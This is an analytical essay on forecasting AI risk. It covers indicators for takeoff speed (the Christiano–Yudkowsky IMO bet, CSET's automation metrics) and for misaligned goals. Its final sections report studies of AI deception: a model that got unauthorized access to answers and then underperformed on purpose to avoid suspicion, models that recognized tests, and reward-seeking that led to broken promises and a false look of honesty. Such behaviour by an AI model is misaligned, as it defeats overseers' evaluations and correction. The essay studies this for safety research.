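The question could still produce a false positive. Suppose a government that censors the internet replaces its human censors with an AI filter, which then blocks a legal news site for most of the country for three months. The answer would be yes, even though officials chose the policy and could reverse it at any time. A false negative is also possible. If an AI system wrongly cut off medical care or disability payments for a tenth of the population, the answer would be no because neither is on the list. The question also leaves out the inadequate response, which was part of what worried the expert.

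Other ideas changed more. One expert imagined an AI disaster that led the United States, China and other countries to coordinate closely on alignment. The final question requires an international body with a budget of $20 million and leaders who understand existential risk, but it doesn't require a disaster. Another expert suggested that AI systems would be buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year on their own. The writers turned this into a question that any of three conditions could satisfy, one of which was that large American companies would make 10% of their purchases through AI without direct human involvement. The superforecasters gave that question a POM of 0.02%, but this is weak evidence about the expert's original idea.

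An alternative is to keep the vague question and appoint people to judge it. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposes a "resolution council" that would give its best estimate when no official figure exists. One question on the list is how long AI will take to go from automating 15% of today's labor to 60%. This is close to what people mean by takeoff speed, but the list marks it as possibly unresolvable. Someone would have to decide what counts as automated work, such as whether a restaurant's ordering screen has replaced a waiter if it can't offer the same personal attention. A council could decide that, but forecasters would then have to predict the council's judgment as well as the event.

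### How far to trust the scores

The sample was tiny, and the experts leaned heavily toward high estimates of risk. The one-minute forecasts may have been a bigger problem, because the researchers used them to choose questions for the longer survey. For questions due by 2030, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute scores was only 0.03. The question about deep learning revenue scored zero on every respondent's one-minute forecasts but ranked second among the near-term questions in the longer survey. The two rounds agreed much better on questions with later due dates.

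Five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators stood in for the experts in the quick round, and they turned out to be poor guides to what the experts would find informative. The question about AI purchasing, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list as a check, came second among the experts' near-term questions. The 62 questions that never reached the longer survey may well include better indicators.

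The method also takes a lot of experts' time. McCaslin and colleagues found experts willing to talk for an hour but much less willing to score questions afterward, and they recommend shorter interviews with only one or two questions from each. Few members of the public have forecast on such questions either. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters by January 2025, who put the chance at 7.9%. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market on the chance of extinction given each of four indicators, had two traders by May 2026.

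Nobody knows yet whether the participants will change their minds as they predicted. The researchers suggest surveying them again once the questions start coming due in 2030. Two of the seven superforecasters who considered combinations of events had already raised their forecasts of extinction about fourfold since the main survey in July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers could not tell whether recent events or the exercise itself caused the increases. Only two of the 13 interview questions had an average predicted effect larger than fourfold if the answer was yes. Small predicted updates are hard to give much weight when forecasts can move this far for unknown reasons.

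Regular surveys of the same people would make such changes easier to study. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. If its members also said in advance how particular events would change their views, researchers could start checking those predictions well before 2030.

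### Using language models to write and score questions

McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models could take over some of the labor, and by early 2026 models could write clear forecasting questions in bulk. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies as starting points. The agents researched each topic on the web, drafted 14,073 questions and added exact conditions. Other agents then rejected questions that seemed trivial, ambiguous or hard to settle, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed.

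A human forecaster checked 100 of the questions when they came due. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions were too flawed to settle or lacked the necessary data, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Their automated system settled about 95% correctly. But the questions covered only the next few months, and the agents did not choose them for what they would reveal about more distant outcomes.

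*CruxBench*, by Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), tests that second skill. The researchers took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked eight language models to propose a crux for each, with an answer due within a set 30-day period. Another model worked out when the answer to each crux became known. The researchers then compared the market's average prices in the 24 hours before and the 24 hours after that moment, with the same KL divergence used in VOI. A crux that nobody could settle scored zero. The score measures how far the market's forecast moved, so nobody has to predict their own change of mind.

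For each crux, the researchers saw how the market reacted to the actual answer, but not how it would have reacted to the opposite one. But more likely answers occur more often, and VOI also gives them more weight, so the average over many cruxes is a fair estimate of how informative a model's questions are.

The best models did only slightly better than a baseline with random timing, and weaker models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from it. Prices move constantly for other reasons, so a question has to be very informative to stand out. Still, a model's score correlated strongly with its general ability (r = 0.90), and the stronger models released since the test may be better at finding cruxes.

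This test would be difficult to apply to AI risk. Dai and colleagues needed hundreds of busy markets on questions that were settled within months. Extinction by 2100 is a single question, and nobody could collect their winnings if the answer were yes, so its market price would be a poor measure of what people believe. Language models could make it much easier to write candidate indicators, but researchers would still have to ask people how the answers would change their forecasts.

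### Indicators from written scenarios

Other groups first describe whole futures, then look for events that would lead to each. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which varied in how fast AI took off and whether companies and countries cooperated. Experts named and ranked the developments most likely to push the world toward each scenario. The organizers matched about 20 of these with possible policies and wrote forecasting questions about them. Around 20 people took part, and five or six forecast each question.

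A scenario can show how events depend on each other, which people can easily miss when they score one question at a time. In one group's story, terrorists use a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries. The scandal builds support for a pause in AI development, and the United States leads the world toward a treaty banning the largest training runs. If such an attack happened and no treaty followed, that would suggest a much more dangerous world.

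But a detailed story is unlikely to come true as written, and some of its details would be just as likely in a different one. In this story, OpenAI is developing GPT-5 in mid-2025. OpenAI did release GPT-5 that August, but the release is little evidence that a treaty will follow. The workshop's participants ranked developments by how much they would drive the world toward a scenario, but a development can be important in two scenarios without helping to distinguish them.

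Governments and researchers continue to use scenarios for planning. The Threshold 2030 conference in October 2024 gave 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters three scenarios of AI progress, according to its *Conference Report*. In Britain, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers policymakers five scenarios. Researchers could take events from scenarios like these and score them by value of information (VOI), as McCaslin and colleagues did with their interviewees' suggestions. The scenarios would also help researchers decide which combinations of events to ask about.

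## Testing fast takeoff against gradual change

McCaslin and colleagues asked people one at a time what would change their minds. Another way to find indicators is to have people with rival models argue until they find an event they predict differently. Two attempts to do this for takeoff speed produced one small bet and a long list of shared forecasts.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins with a 2008 debate about takeoff speed between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and Robin Hanson, who expected AI to transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had. In September 2021, Yudkowsky took up the question again with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

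Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones but runs away at 1.001, so a tiny change in design makes a huge difference. He thought the decisive AI system might be an odd prototype with no profitable predecessor. Christiano replied that weaker systems would come first. If one AI could improve itself to a far superhuman level in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, and that earlier AI would have been the decisive one.

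Christiano's gradual takeoff would still be extremely fast by historical standards. He expected the world economy to double over a four-year period, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before AI did anything more drastic. Kapoor and Narayanan expect far slower change. Weak economic growth can therefore count against Christiano's model, but it can't show whether Yudkowsky's model or Kapoor and Narayanan's is right.

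Yudkowsky and Christiano had great difficulty finding a bet that would resolve within a few years, because both expected the near future to follow existing trends. Yudkowsky described his own scenario as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to measure. Christiano wanted to measure revenue, because an ability that many people value should earn money. Yudkowsky thought regulation and bureaucracy would stop even powerful AI from earning much, so low revenue would not count against his model. In his example, designing a new vaccine takes a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years.

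Yudkowsky's model was also hard to test because it allowed so many outcomes. Christiano expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if a massive leap within two years led lots of programmers to adopt it. When a forecast spreads probability this widely, no outcome counts much for or against it.

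Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing on a bet about economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like Christiano's model coming true. But Yudkowsky could win the bet only if the world ended before that growth occurred.

The bet Yudkowsky and Christiano did make came out of a discussion that November. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and Christiano put the chance at about 1%. Christiano raised his forecast after looking through past exams and finding that solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for a gold medal.

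*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky would win if an AI reached the gold-medal standard at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before that contest and kept to the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this a less than 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Christiano also gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of those contests.

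Yudkowsky and Christiano bet reputation on whether there would be a gold medal, which Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. A gold would have a likelihood ratio of two in Yudkowsky's favor, so an observer who had trusted the two men equally should then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. Without a gold, the ratio would be 0.92 divided by 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favor. Christiano also wrote that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. By the averaging rule, four contests without a gold would have lowered his 30% only to about 28%.

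In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI gave its model the same two sessions of four and a half hours that human contestants get, with no tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

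The two AI models' gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are weak evidence about takeoff, partly because the models were lucky in which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything AI systems had solved, and both models missed it. If one of the five had been as hard as the sixth, the models would have fallen short of gold.

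Christiano had also warned beforehand that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Companies had invested little in theorem proving, so a sudden advance there would not contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded, well-funded fields. One commenter thought even a ratio of two was far too high because neither man had studied the question much, and suggested about 1.05.

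A much more famous result followed 16 months later, on November 20, 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky calling the result "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", which people had named in advance.

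Yudkowsky had been less definite in 2021, when he and Christiano discussed this event. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that AI would prove the hypothesis before world output was growing steadily by 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of such a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the world ended within five years, and 65% if it ended later. He also suspected that AI might manage the proof while still far from general intelligence. These forecasts are for slightly different events, but they suggest that a proof would favor Yudkowsky's view by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 to 2.

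Williams also considers the opposite interpretation, that the intelligence needed for such a proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. An AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Takeoff speed depends most on whether such abilities also let AI accelerate AI research.

### A search that found mostly agreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the automation of AI research. Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and Sayash Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology* attended, and spent two days with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini looking for near-term events on which they strongly disagreed. All three were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought their co-authors into the discussion, and the group published a joint essay in Asterisk that November.

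Much of the essay depends on what its authors mean by "strong AGI". They mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper, including learning new tasks and coordinating with others. Besides the forecasts about benchmarks, they agree on the following:

- **Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology.** When AI takes over one part of a job, people move to another part.
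- **Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.** At the start of that year, people will still do most jobs and AI will not be discovering new science independently, a forecast that the mathematics of 2026 has already put under strain.
- **AI may still fail at simple errands at the end of 2029.** Asked to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, it might get lost in the menus and then lie about having finished.
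- **AI will matter at least as much as the internet.**

The fast-takeoff model predicts gradual change until AI can do all AI research, which is why the two camps could agree on so much. The *AI 2027* writers also accepted the forecast about 2029 "only barely". When their scenario came out in April 2025, the median date for strong AGI was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. By November 2025, the medians had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen, so none of the three would have to change his mind much if strong AGI had not arrived by 2029.

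The camps disagree about what happens once AI can do all of AI research. *AI 2027* predicts a dramatic acceleration, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data, which a better-designed system cannot remove. However, they have said that their whole thesis is "more likely" to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one. This is one of the few indicators that a camp has agreed in advance would count as evidence against its own view.

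Proponents of fast takeoff and of gradual change also disagree about how far benchmark scores reflect real work. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that humans will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, however high the scores go.

Their third disagreement is about how quickly capabilities spread beyond the laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that developers can build strong AGI in a laboratory at all, because they think very capable AI must learn from use in the world. The *AI 2027* writers expect developers to fix the failures behind the botched flight booking within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Kapoor and Narayanan think it will take much longer.

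At the end of the essay, the two camps said they were working together on metrics that would show early which future was coming. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), CSET's report on the workshop, offers an initial list of candidate metrics. Larsen co-wrote the report, and Kapoor took part in the discussions. Steve Newman, who heads the Golden Gate Institute for AI, helped organize the workshop and draft the report.

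### Why automated AI research is the main test

Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they imagined automation differently. The report describes four possibilities:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research. Its help raises productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, then a hundredfold. Faster progress soon removes any remaining bottlenecks.
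- **Fizzle.** AI also takes over more and more of the research, but each round of work yields too little to sustain the acceleration, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI automates some activities, such as coding and running experiments, but not others, such as devising new research programs. The activities left to humans limit the overall pace. The name comes from a rule in computing about how the slow parts of a system limit the gain from speeding up the rest.
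- **Expanding pie.** Each time AI takes over some work, researchers find that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very rapid, but humans remain central.

These possibilities look alike for a long time. If AI does a share p of the work instantly and humans do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. That is 1.1 times the original speed at a share of 10%, 2.5 times at 60%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. If humans must always do a fifth of the work, research can never go more than five times as fast. An observer who sees the share rise from 10% to 60% still can't tell an explosion from the Amdahl's law model, because the two differ on whether AI will ever do the last fifth.

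Each camp can also explain away evidence against its view. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress would see this as a sign that the models' general intelligence was limited, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. When AI takes over more research tasks, it is the person who expects slow progress who has to explain the evidence. Someone who expects fast progress sees the start of a self-reinforcing process, but the other can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to define and check, so AI will soon run out of similar ones.

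The workshop participants still wanted better data. The measures they proposed fall into three groups.

| What to measure | Examples | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Doing long tasks; doing "messy" tasks with vague goals; learning new facts and skills on the job | Can give early warning | Hard to define, and not direct measures of research automation |
| Skill at AI research | Benchmarks for engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy | Repeatable numbers | Unlike real working conditions |
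| Use inside AI companies | Size of tasks given to AI; spending and hiring; the gap between internal and public models; the pace of research; researchers' impressions | Shows what happens in practice | May come late, and companies may keep it secret |

Toner and colleagues present the research skills as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom and strategy at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, ideas and strategy. Good evidence about those skills may not appear until shortly before full automation, so they suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next. They marked three measures in the table as especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks AI can do, the pace of AI research, and researchers' impressions.

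If researchers kept taking on new kinds of work as AI took over their old tasks, that would support the expanding-pie model. If a company gave more computing power to experiments designed by AI than to those designed by people, that would show that it trusts AI's research judgment. Hiring is a weaker measure, because in a fast takeoff AI could sideline researchers before any company dismissed them.

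### What the newest figures measure

**Length of tasks.** The evaluation group METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found in November that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

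Toner and colleagues think a high degree of automation probably requires AI to complete tasks that take people several months. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. If the length of task AI can complete keeps growing at the current pace from 27 hours, it will reach 500 hours in about 15 months, or early 2028. But AI would succeed at tasks of that length only half the time, and a laboratory would want much better odds before handing over its research. The tasks behind the 27-hour figure also have checkable answers, and Kapoor and Narayanan already expect AI to do well on such tasks. METR's finding that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks counts more against their view.

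**Pace of research.** Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, using its own code as the unseen text. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

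Fast takeoff implies this kind of break, but the break alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Better training data or a good human idea could also bend the curve, and the figures come from one company's models. Neither side of the 2021 debate treated such a curve as a strong test of its view. Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether graphs of loss would look unusual as AI approached general intelligence, and Yudkowsky gave no definite forecast.

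**Share of research led by AI.** In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This indicator comes closest to measuring what the two camps disagree about, but the estimates are Anthropic's own and rely on ratings by its own models. Work led by Claude also still takes some human time.

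Even if Claude did that 26% instantly and without help, the formula above gives a speedup of only 1.35 times. Both camps expect a moderate gain like this from partial automation, so the rate of increase in Claude's share is more informative. If the share kept growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% in early 2028, about when METR's trend reaches three-month tasks. The expanding pie and Amdahl's law models both imply that the share will level off before then.

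In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

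OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of an employee's standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that models with equal scores can differ greatly in usefulness. The weaknesses Epoch found are also on the upper rungs of the ladder, in having ideas and judging what matters. But a single test can't show whether the gap is closing, and a model at 82% of the standard may already save an employee a lot of time.

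Kapoor and Narayanan made their position more specific in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published that November with Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They still expect people and organizations to set the pace of AI's effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks.

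This makes their model harder to test with impressive results in mathematics and coding, which they already expect. But their claim that the chasm exists can be tested. Epoch's findings fit it, while METR's finding of progress on hard-to-score tasks suggests that AI is improving on both sides of the chasm. To see whether the chasm is growing, evaluators would have to give successive models the same open-ended work and compare the gains with those on checkable tasks.

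**Growth and productivity.** The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The upward revision reflected consumer spending and business investment fueled by the construction of AI infrastructure. Building a data center adds to output immediately, whether or not the AI inside it ever makes anyone more productive, so heavy investment is poor evidence of how far AI has spread through the economy.

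Productivity is a better measure of that. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, which was at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double.

Kapoor and Narayanan would expect slow productivity growth, but it barely counts against the faster scenarios. *AI 2027* also predicts that AI will spread slowly until strong AGI arrives, and Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold back growth until very late. Slow growth matters more for Christiano's gradual takeoff, in which AI has huge economic effects before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If AI approaches full automation of its own research while productivity grows by 2% a year, little time will remain for the four-year doubling of economic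 output he expected.

### Results that would embarrass one side

The next table shows what each model implies for these measures. The entries are inferences from the two models, not forecasts published by either camp.

| Measure | Fast takeoff | AI as normal technology | Embarrassing for fast takeoff | Embarrassing for normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Keep doubling at least as fast, and messy tasks follow | Keep growing on checkable tasks but lag on messy ones | A stall of a year or more, even on checkable tasks | AI reliably completes messy projects lasting months by 2028 |
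| Pretraining loss | Falls faster as AI does more of the research | The burst fades as easy gains run out | A return to the 2022–2025 pace while AI leads most research | Repeated acceleration with no increase in computing power |
| Share of research AI leads | Approaches 100%, and progress speeds up many times over | Rises, but people keep finding work that AI can't do | AI leads almost everything, and progress barely speeds up | A company withdraws its human researchers and progress accelerates |
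| Epoch AI's own work | Models soon meet the employee standard on most tasks | Models improve, but judgment and originality lag | The same failures after several more generations of models | Models meet the standard on open-ended work they have never practiced |
| US productivity | Little change until strong AGI, then a sharp break | A slow rise over decades | Ordinary growth for many years after strong AGI arrives | Growth of 10% a year soon after AI automates its own research |

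The most revealing results would combine two of these measures, the share of research led by AI and the speed of research. A high share alone is compatible with every model. Suppose that by early 2028 Anthropic reports a share above 90%, but researchers elsewhere find that progress per unit of computing power is no faster than in 2026. *AI 2027* would then need an explanation for what was still holding research back. If progress had instead become ten times faster, Kapoor and Narayanan could still say that effects outside the laboratory would be slow, but their argument about bottlenecks in research would have failed.

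A result inside the laboratory might also take a while to affect anything outside it. Toner and colleagues write that the delay would depend on sample efficiency, meaning how little data an AI system needs to learn a new task, and on how far a field relies on serial experiments, in which researchers must see one result before they can design the next test. An AI system that needs little data and can practice in simulation might move from AI research into medicine or manufacturing almost at once, while one that needs large amounts of data from each new field, or months of trial and error, would give governments some time to respond. Researchers could measure sample efficiency now by tracking how much new data each generation of models needs to learn an unfamiliar task.

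Outsiders can run Epoch's test or look up productivity, but only the companies know how much of their research AI leads and how far ahead their internal models are of their public ones. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues found that such information came almost entirely from voluntary, patchy disclosures. Companies may also choose to disclose figures that attract investors. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier AI do little to make these measures public. Workshop participants favored more transparency but disagreed about whether to require it. Some who had worked in government said that companies were already willing to share information informally and that a strict legal duty could lead company lawyers to limit this sharing.

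## Testing whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals

Measures of speed are little help in predicting whether AI systems will have dangerous goals, so this dispute needs other indicators. People who expect training to produce misaligned systems by default disagree about whether there will be clear warning signs. That leaves three models with different predictions about the next few years: training won't produce misaligned systems by default, it will and there will be clear signs, or it will without clear signs.

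### Three models and what they predict

In the correctable-fault model, AI systems misbehave while they are still weak, developers notice, and the fixes keep working as the systems improve. The worsening-fault model also predicts visible misbehavior, but greater capability or further training makes it worse faster than developers can remove it. In the hidden-failure model, capable systems behave well whenever people could catch and correct them, and their dangerous aims show only when they are strong enough to act on them.

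Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a similar range of scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible but can be prevented with substantial engineering effort. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people. The scenarios differ in how hard safety is, but Anthropic warns that the worst of them "might look like optimistic scenarios up until very powerful AI systems are created".

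While an AI system with unwanted aims is weak, it does best by cooperating, because people would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. Once people can no longer stop it, it loses that reason and might stop cooperating, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that developers can practice only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then succeed on the first try with a system that could.

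The table shows what each model implies for things people could measure before any catastrophe. The entries are inferences from the models.

| Measure | Correctable fault | Worsening fault | Hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating by successive AI systems on the same test | Falls and stays low | Rises despite fixes | Falls |
| Behavior when a system believes nobody is checking | As good as in tests | As bad as in tests | Worse than in tests, by a growing margin |
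| Effect of a fix on unfamiliar tasks | Carries over | Wears off with more training | Carries over only where the system expects checks |
| Attempts to conceal misbehavior | Become rarer | Become more common, and people catch many of them | Clumsy at first, then seem to stop |

### Why good behavior reveals so little

Suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of behaving well in safety tests under the correctable-fault model, 85% under the hidden-failure model and 30% under the worsening-fault model. If an observer initially considers the correctable-fault and hidden-failure models equally likely, seeing good behavior lowers their probability for the hidden-failure model from 50% to 0.85 / (0.90 + 0.85), or about 49%. If they instead start with even odds between the correctable-fault and worsening-fault models, the same result lowers their probability for the worsening-fault model from 50%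 to 0.30 / (0.90 + 0.30), or 25%.

Running more tests helps only if the results are independent. Ten independent good results would lower the probability of hidden failure from 50% to 36%, and 52 would lower it to below 5%. But a system that conceals its aims in one test has the same reason to conceal them in the next, so 52 good results from one system may provide little more evidence than one.

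Good behavior can even make hidden failure look more likely. If the observer initially gives each of the three models a probability of one third, a good result raises hidden failure to 41%, because the worsening-fault model drops to 15% and the other two become more likely. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 1% with correctable faults, 20% with worsening faults, which people would at least see coming, and 50% with hidden failure. The observer's forecast of catastrophe would then be 23.7% before the test, 24.1% after a good result and 22.7% after a bad one. With other numbers, a good result would lower the forecast, but the size of the drop depends mostly on how likely the observer thought hidden failure was before the test, and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe.

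### Whether anyone can test for hidden failure

Critics object that no evidence could count against the hidden-failure model, because its proponents can treat misbehavior as evidence that AI is dangerous and good behavior as a sign that the system is hiding something. Someone who became more worried whichever way a test came out would be breaking the averaging rule for forecasts, but the model doesn't require this. In the example with three models, a bad result would lower the probability of hidden failure from 33% to 16%. Critics can still fairly complain that no reassuring result on an ordinary safety test would count heavily against the model.

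People who hold the model reply that it explains the lack of evidence, because a system that can plan, and knows that people will retrain it if it misbehaves, has a reason to pass tests whatever its aims are. They also argue that if nobody can test for a danger of this size, developers should refrain from building systems that might pose it. Anthropic took a related position in 2023, writing that signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot" and that developers should assume they may be in one until they have sufficient evidence that they aren't. The difficulty of detecting the danger is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make hidden failure any more probable.

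Parts of the model are easier to test. A system that hides dangerous aims must recognize when people are checking, change its behavior in response, and hide its reasoning. AI systems are unlikely to become good at all of this suddenly, so weaker ones should sometimes try to hide things and get caught.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of each part. During Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos, a model got unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognized that it was being tested on whether it would side with its users or its grader (the process that scores its work), and sided with the users. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal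 activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, including some episodes where nobody had mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it.

None of these examples involves a long-term plan, and people discovered all of them, as the correctable-fault model predicts. If researchers stop finding such cases, it will matter whether monitors of the systems' internal activity also stop finding them. Asking the systems about their behavior cannot replace this monitoring, because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

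A stronger test would convince a system that nobody is checking. Suppose a system with hidden aims behaves well 20% of the time when the setup convinces it and 85% when it doesn't, while a system without such aims behaves well 90% of the time either way. If the setup is convincing half the time, good behavior lowers the probability of hidden aims from 50% to 37%. If it is convincing one time in ten, good behavior lowers the probability only to 47%. Such tests will become less informative if systems get better at recognizing them. A system might also behave well in private until it had something to gain, so the setup would have to include an apparent chance to gain power.

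### Reward-seeking during training

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed the checks rewarded, rather than hiding the checks from it.

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A reward-seeking model does what it predicts the grader will reward, even if it can tell that its users or developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend.

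To separate the two, the researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, describing what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and the leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the copies then behave differently, each following the grader's preferences as described in its documents, the original model was probably reward-seeking. In early trials the documents described only one authority's wishes, and the models often generalized those wishes to the other authorities.

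The researchers applied this method to saved versions, or checkpoints, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its assignment only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
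|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it thought would score well, as the table's other column shows. An evaluator who saw only the copies that believed in an honest grader would miss this and conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy, since their rate of broken promises fell from 24% to 9%. Before the late checkpoint read any of the documents, it broke the promise at close to the 87% rate in the table, so the original fault was easy to see. The experiment shows how a model could come to look honest while still prioritizing what the grader rewards.

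The same trend appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, four successive checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference. When the documents described disagreements between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the models' choices changed much less. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

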